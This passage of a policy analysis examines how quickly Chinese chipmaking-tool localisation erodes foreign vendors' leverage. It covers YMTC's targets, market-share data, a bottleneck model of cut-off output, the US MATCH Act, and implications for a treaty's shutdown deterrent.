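YMTC has the most ambitious plan for replacing foreign tools in a large fab. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company wants Chinese suppliers to provide up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory. The firm target appears to be lower, as *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives a minimum of 60%, compared with just over half at the third factory. Construction should start in 2027,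 and YMTC had not placed formal orders by early November 2026.

It is unclear from the reports whether YMTC's 70% target refers to machines or spending. If it refers to machines, and Chinese tools cost 55% as much as foreign ones, they would account for about 56% of its spending. YMTC is also an unusually favourable case, because American suppliers have already withdrawn their support and making flash memory relies heavily on etching and deposition, where Chinese firms are strongest. Even so, advanced flash memory still depends on foreign equipment, according to the headline of Li (2026), *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

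Chinese toolmakers have won some of their new business by cutting prices. AMEC's revenue grew by 36.6% in 2025, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by 1.9 percentage points to 39.2%. At ACM Research, which makes cleaning tools mostly in Shanghai, the margin fell from 50.1% to 44.4%. Tom's Hardware reports that Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham & Co., attributes the falling margins to Chinese vendors undercutting one another to win orders that once went to foreign firms.

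Margins remained under pressure in the first half of 2026. According to Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in that period, but most did not improve their gross margins. The two largest increases in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment. These firms are not in trouble; AMEC, for example, still made a net profit of about 17% of its revenue in 2025. But a long price war would leave smaller firms with less money to develop the tools that China still lacks, unless the state made up the difference.

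Fabs typically need 18 to 24 months to qualify a new etching or deposition tool for an advanced production line. SMIC reportedly lost yield in 2025 because of problems maintaining and validating equipment. It also has foreign tools standing idle because sanctioned suppliers no longer provide parts and service on normal terms.

### Which foreign vendors lost sales

The change is clearest in Japanese toolmakers' sales to China. The five largest sold 1.47 trillion yen of equipment there in the year to March 2026, 12% less than the year before and their first recorded fall, according to Nikkei figures in 凤凰网科技. The three that make front-end tools (Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric) sold 20% less. Among makers of tools for later steps, Advantest's sales of chip testers to China rose by about 20%, and sales at Disco, which makes wafer-cutting machines, rose by nearly 10%.

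China's total market barely changed, at $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025, so weak demand does not explain the Japanese losses. Chinese toolmakers probably won some of the business, but Japanese sales were also falling from a peak inflated by stockpiling. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 27% in early 2026. ASML and KLA also sold less in China in 2025, although neither has much Chinese competition. Lin and colleagues conclude from this that fabs had bought some machines early.

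Of the American firms, Applied Materials sold 12% less in China in 2025, while Lam sold 36% more. According to the Bernstein report, Lam's gain came from orders by makers of advanced logic chips, who use many of its machines and could still buy most of its dry etchers. This doesn't fit well with the idea that fear of disablement was driving purchases. Chipmakers worried about foreign governments should worry more about the American government than the Japanese one, yet Lam gained while Tokyo Electron lost a fifth of its Chinese sales.

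### Growth before and after May 2024

If Bloomberg's May 2024 report of a kill switch sped up replacement, Chinese toolmakers should have gained share faster afterwards. Annual figures are too coarse to isolate a change in that month, but 2025 was the first full year after the story. MIR's figure for 2021 and Bernstein's for 2024 can be combined into a rough series for purchases, and the two firms' agreement on 2025 gives some support for combining them.

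| Measure of Chinese share | Before | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of front-end tools in China | Up about 2 percentage points a year, 2021–24 | Up 5 points |
| World sales of deposition tools | Up about 1 point a year, 2019–24 | Up 2.4 points |
| World sales of etching and cleaning tools | Up about 1 point a year, 2019–24 | Up just over 1 point |
| World sales of ion implanters | Down, 2019–24 | Up 2.8 points |
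| World sales of lithography tools | Almost no change, 2019–24 | Still only 0.2% of the market |

Replacement did speed up, though not for every tool. Polishing made its big jump in 2023, before the story. AMEC's revenue grew 36.6% in 2025, which was no faster than usual. Its revenue that year was more than five times its 2020 level, an average growth rate of at least 38% a year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) suggests a slowdown. It reports that six Chinese firms had 1.2% of world sales in 2021, 5.6% in 2024 and 6.5% in 2025. But its total for the world market in 2025, $41.4 billion, is lower than the industry association SEMI's figure for China alone, so these shares deserve little weight.

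Stockpiling of foreign machines exaggerates how much growth in the Chinese share of tool purchases has sped up. Suppose Chinese fabs spent 100 each year, with 16 going to Chinese tools in 2024 and 21 in 2025, and in 2024 they bought 5 worth of foreign machines they would otherwise have bought in 2025. Without those early purchases, the Chinese share would have been 16.8% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. It would still have risen faster than before, but by 3.2 percentage points instead of 5.

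The American controls of December 2024 could explain whatever is left, since they gave fabs a new reason to buy Chinese machines throughout 2025. The controls also added Chinese toolmakers such as Hwatsing to the Entity List, which may have slowed those firms by cutting them off from American parts. Nobody has published monthly purchase data that would show whether fabs changed their orders between May and December.

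Chinese memory makers have sharply raised their plans for new factories because of a worldwide boom in memory chips, and a global shortage of equipment is pushing buyers towards any supplier that can deliver. Both should help Chinese toolmakers in 2026 whether or not anyone fears a remote shutdown, so later gains will be hard to attribute to that fear.

Shares rose faster for deposition tools and ion implanters but hardly moved for lithography, even though the story was about scanners. This does not rule out an effect, because fabs had no domestic immersion scanner to buy. Aishengna's founding is more informative. The state set up the company nine months before the story, so the story cannot explain its creation, though it could have affected later funding.

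There is little sign that fear of a shutdown changed fab managers' habits. In May 2026, two years after the kill-switch story, AMEC's chief executive, Gerald Yin, complained on state television that Chinese customers still chose foreign tools out of habit. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, appeared with him and urged fabs to start by testing Chinese tools on up to 100 wafers. Yin wants to sell more tools, but he would have had less reason to complain if customers were already hurrying to replace foreign machines.

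The time needed to qualify a tool also limits what the 2025 figures could show. An advanced fab that installed a new Chinese etcher the day after Bloomberg's story would normally have finished qualifying it between November 2025 and May 2026. The fab could immediately have ordered more of the Chinese machines it already trusted, but large orders for newly qualified machines would appear mainly in the figures for 2026 and 2027, which the memory boom will make difficult to interpret.

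## How quickly the vendors' leverage wears away

Even if Chinese toolmakers doubled their market share again, China's chip production could remain almost as easy to shut down as it is now. A wafer has to pass through every step in a fab, so after a cut-off a country can make only as many chips as its scarcest domestic tool can process. An average localisation rate doesn't show how scarce that tool is.

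### Why the average misleads

Suppose a country's fabs process 100 units of wafers a month, and every wafer needs etching, cleaning and lithography. Domestic tools can handle 37 units at etching, 30 at cleaning and 1 at lithography, and foreign machines do the rest. These capacities are invented, though they are close to Chinese toolmakers' shares of purchases in 2025. If all the foreign machines stopped, the domestic etchers would have room for 37 units but would receive only 1 with a pattern on it. Output would equal the smallest of the three capacities:

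min(37, 30, 1) = 1

The table compares two ways of improving on this.

| Domestic tools | Etching | Cleaning | Lithography | Average | Output after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37 | 30 | 1 | 22.7 | 1 |
| With more etchers | 60 | 30 | 1 | 30.3 | 1 |
| With more scanners | 37 | 30 | 25 | 30.7 | 25 |

The two improvements raise the average almost equally, but only the extra scanners increase chip output. Once lithography passed 30 units, adding scanners would no longer increase output either until cleaning capacity rose to match.

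China's real bottleneck may be about as tight as the hypothetical one. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts domestic lithography production at around 1% of the country's needs. The figure is probably lower for advanced chips, since the scanners Chinese firms have sold for years are for older chips.

All of this assumes that the foreign machines stop. Under an export ban alone, output stays at 100.

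### Etching vendors lose their leverage first

The same example shows how much damage each vendor could do alone. If only the foreign etching firms left, output would fall by 63, from 100 to 37. Once domestic etchers could handle 60 units, the loss would be 40, and at 100 units it would be zero. The lithography vendor could impose a loss of 99 the whole time. If it had already joined a cut-off, the etching firms would add nothing by joining too, because output would already be down to 1.

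Since these vendors are in different countries, some governments will lose their leverage before others. The United States is strong in etching and deposition, where Chinese firms are catching up, while the scanners come from the Netherlands and Japan. Washington will therefore increasingly need its allies to stop a Chinese fab. Measurement tools are an exception, since KLA leads that market and Chinese firms have made less progress there. But American toolmakers have already stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs, and those fabs are still running, so Washington has used up much of the leverage it had through its own companies.

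Allies may also refuse to cooperate. ChinaTalk notes that in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments told companies to keep working, and Washington dropped the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk considers the dispute over chip tools less explosive because the three governments have been negotiating for years and the allies have already accepted some American authority over these machines.

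### What else sets the pace

Chipmaking tools last for decades, so foreign machines stay in use long after a country starts buying domestic ones. If machines last 20 years and the fleet stays the same size, fabs replace 5% of it each year. If a fifth of the replacements are domestic, the domestic share of the fleet grows by about one percentage point a year. Even if every replacement were domestic, half of a fleet that began entirely foreign would still be foreign after ten years. Vendors can therefore have leverage from being able to disable machines even after refusing sales no longer gives them any, provided that the old machines still depend on their vendor or contain a working switch.

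Some of ChinaTalk's experts expect advanced tools to stop working within a year without service, but YMTC has kept making flash memory since its American vendors left in 2022.

Parts may explain much of the difference. ChinaTalk expects China to find replacement parts harder to get than engineers. A DUV scanner, for instance, uses up its laser, which usually comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A fab that stockpiles lasers could keep its scanners running longer, and each purchase of spares weakens the threat of service denial without raising the localisation rate.

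New domestic tools don't reduce the vendors' leverage until fabs can use them in production. A fab typically spends 18 to 24 months approving an etching or deposition tool for an advanced line. A government in a hurry could shorten this by skipping some of the tests and accepting more ruined wafers. Commercial forecasts may therefore overstate how long a determined state would have to wait, because they predict when a tool will be good enough to make money.

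A rough scanner might also be good enough for some of a chip's layers. Suppose a chip takes 40 exposures, of which 10 are fine, and domestic scanners can do the other 30. The fab can then save its foreign scanners for the fine layers, so each one supports four times as many wafers as before. That would help a great deal if the vendor denied service and the foreign scanners failed one by one. If a kill switch stopped them all at once, the fab could not print the fine layers and would make none of these chips. Rough domestic scanners therefore undermine service denial before they undermine a kill switch.

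How much protection domestic tools give depends on which chips the state wants. Many weapons and cars use older chips, and a country could protect its supply of those from a shutdown while its supply of AI chips remained exposed. If its most important uses need only 5 units of output, the first 5 units made with domestic lithography are worth far more than the next 5. The loss a foreign government can threaten may then fall quickly in value while barely falling in number of chips.

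### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act may soon test some of these arguments. Its first version, dated 27 March (US House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026), in effect set a legal test for a bottleneck by requiring officials to list, within 60 days, the tools that no "country of concern", such as China, makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It automatically listed all immersion DUV scanners and some etching and deposition tools. ASML currently needs a licence only for its more advanced immersion machines, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026).

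Servicing these tools at China's advanced fabs would have required a licence that officials would normally refuse. The draft defined servicing to include remote help, training, and software or firmware updates as well as repairs.

Toolmakers in the United States and abroad objected, and the sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, produced a milder version in mid-April. Freifeld, who saw it, reported for Reuters that it dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which etch at very low temperatures, but kept the one on immersion scanners. It also barred foreign firms from selling to plants run by SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT if those plants were already off limits to American tools. Servicing still needed a licence, but officials no longer had to refuse by default. Lobbying may explain these changes better than strategy does, but they left in place the countrywide ban on the tools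 China finds hardest to replace.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, on the grounds that the machines contain American technology or were made with it. The March draft allowed one 90-day extension and acknowledged that China might use the delay to stockpile. A fab could therefore have up to 240 days, or about eight months, to buy lasers and other spares before the restrictions took effect.

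By 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said that the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act would include it. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had since agreed to add the MATCH Act, and that Tim Scott's endorsement was the last they needed. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) says that the final vote should come before the holiday recess.

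If the bill passed, its effect would depend on how strictly the government enforced it. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to have discretion over enforcement and notes that President Trump wants to stay on good terms with Xi Jinping. A later president could use the law much more aggressively.

### The arguments for and against acting now

Supporters want to act while China still needs the machines. People's Daily Online quotes Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying in April that without these tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Baumgartner argued the United States must not leave "back doors" through which China might buy what it needs to leap ahead. 葉 reports that Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort in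 the Senate, says keeping advanced tools out of China is necessary to stop it from developing its own chip industry.

Mast's claim is too broad, because a service cut-off would not stop every fab at once and China can make older chips with its own scanners. The claim is much more plausible for advanced chips.

The Dutch objections are partly about who decides. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". He then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Dutch members of parliament came closer to the argument about replacement when they warned that Washington might undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague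 Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). They also have a national company to defend. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%.

Beijing calls the American controls coercion. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July it condemned the plan to add the MATCH Act and two other bills to the defence package. Rules that the State Council issued in April let China take countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries, and Reiners thinks that Beijing might punish the Netherlands as a warning to others. Chinese officials have an interest in keeping the machines serviced, but the threat of retaliation is credible. China's 2025 controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, hit European firms even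 though the dispute was with Washington.

The *New Momentum* report from CSIS adds that the countries imposing the controls would also bear a cost. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. If these two companies lost output, buyers everywhere would probably pay more. The vendors' leverage could therefore shrink even if China develops no new tools, because other governments will be less willing to stop Chinese fabs as the world grows more dependent on their chips.

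ChinaTalk found that faster replacement is a greater concern for etching and deposition than for lithography. If ASML's scanners became inoperable, advanced chipmaking in China might end for some years, according to ChinaTalk. The author admits to being biased here, as someone who considers the general argument about faster replacement weak.

### Using leverage or holding it back

A government that cuts off servicing to a fab loses some of its ability to threaten that fab later. It can offer to resume the service, but the offer loses value as the fab finds other engineers and parts. The vendor may also lose the updates and visits through which it would send a shutdown command. The March draft defined servicing to include both, so refusing a licence would have ended them.

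Whether this matters depends on what the leverage is for. If Washington wants China to make fewer AI chips over the next few years, each month it delays cutting off service lets the scanners print more of them. If it wants to bargain with China or deter a future breakout, cutting off service now would use up much of its leverage.

CSIS makes the strongest case for holding back. It argues that the United States should export more critical technology to China because a country gains power by making things that others cannot do without. But exports also let Chinese fabs make chips, and Chinese toolmakers learn from foreign machines. If a vendor sells freely, its customers may depend on it less in ten years than they do today.

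The supporters' argument that the time to act is now applies better to some tools than to others. Leverage over etching is disappearing anyway, so a government that waits may soon have none left, but a cut-off would also speed up the loss more than it would for other tools. Leverage over lithography should last longer, and using it would probably do less to hasten a substitute. A government could therefore wait before cutting off scanners, if it can accept the chips that China makes in the meantime.

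Under the softened bill, officials could license ASML's engineers to keep working in Chinese fabs and withdraw them later by refusing licences, one fab at a time if they chose. But the fabs would still be under a standing threat, and might start looking for replacements before officials refused any licence.

A government could also slow the loss of its leverage without stopping any fab, by denying parts to Chinese toolmakers. The March draft did this by barring American and allied technology from any facility that a Chinese toolmaker owned or controlled. ChinaTalk's account of the later bill mentions only chipmakers and advanced fabs as targets. Restricting parts is promising because only domestic scanners can relieve the lithography bottleneck. The danger is that Chinese suppliers of lenses, lasers and stages would then gain the customers they have lacked.

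None of these governments can count on acting at the best moment. According to Reiners, the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips, unrelated to the state of Chinese scanners, revived it.

### What this means for a treaty

A treaty deterrent has to make leaving unprofitable, so its strength depends on how many chips a departing state could still make. Suppose the scanner vendor is the only one to act, and the other steps can still handle 100 units a month. Over a normal year the fabs would make 1,200 units. If domestic scanners can handle d units a month and the foreign ones stop at once, the state makes 12d units in the first year. If the foreign ones instead fail evenly over m months, for m up to 12, it makes

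12d + (100 − d) × m / 2

The table gives the first year's output for three levels of domestic lithography.

| Domestic scanner capacity (units a month) | Foreign scanners stop at once | They fail evenly over three months | They fail evenly over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 161 | 606 |
| 10 | 120 | 255 | 660 |
| 25 | 300 | 413 | 750 |

Suppose that leaving is worthwhile only if the state can make at least 240 units in that first year. A working kill switch deters the state until its domestic scanners reach 20 units a month. Service denial that takes three months to stop the machines deters it only until domestic scanners reach about 9 units a month, and service denial that takes a year never deters it. A threat that works when the parties sign the treaty can therefore fail later, even if nobody breaks a rule and the switch still functions.

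A state that expects this can stay in the treaty, maintain its foreign scanners, and leave once its own machines can make enough of its chips. The other members would need another way to enforce the agreement by then, and they cannot be sure how long they have, because forecasts of when China will have a good domestic scanner differ by years.

The members would therefore have to measure the threat again every year or so, and the localisation rate would be the wrong measure. In the example, domestic capacities of 37, 30 and 20 average only 29, yet the kill switch has just stopped being a deterrent. Inspectors would need to know how many domestic scanners had passed a fab's tests, how many wafers they processed, and whether they could print the finest layers of an AI chip. They would also need to count spare lasers and other parts, because those determine how long service denial takes to work.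 ASML's engineers already see much of this when they visit, but outsiders would lose that source of information if a government had ordered the engineers home before the treaty began.

The treaty could also limit how many domestic scanners each declared fab may install, which would preserve the threat of a shutdown for longer. China would be giving up its best protection against a foreign shutdown, so it would presumably want a major concession in return, such as a say in who can order a shutdown.

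A treaty should not copy one rule in the MATCH Act draft. The draft called for a yearly review of bottleneck tools, but officials were to judge China's machines as they stood on the day the bill became law, so immersion scanners would stay listed as bottlenecks even after Chinese firms had learned to make good ones in large numbers.
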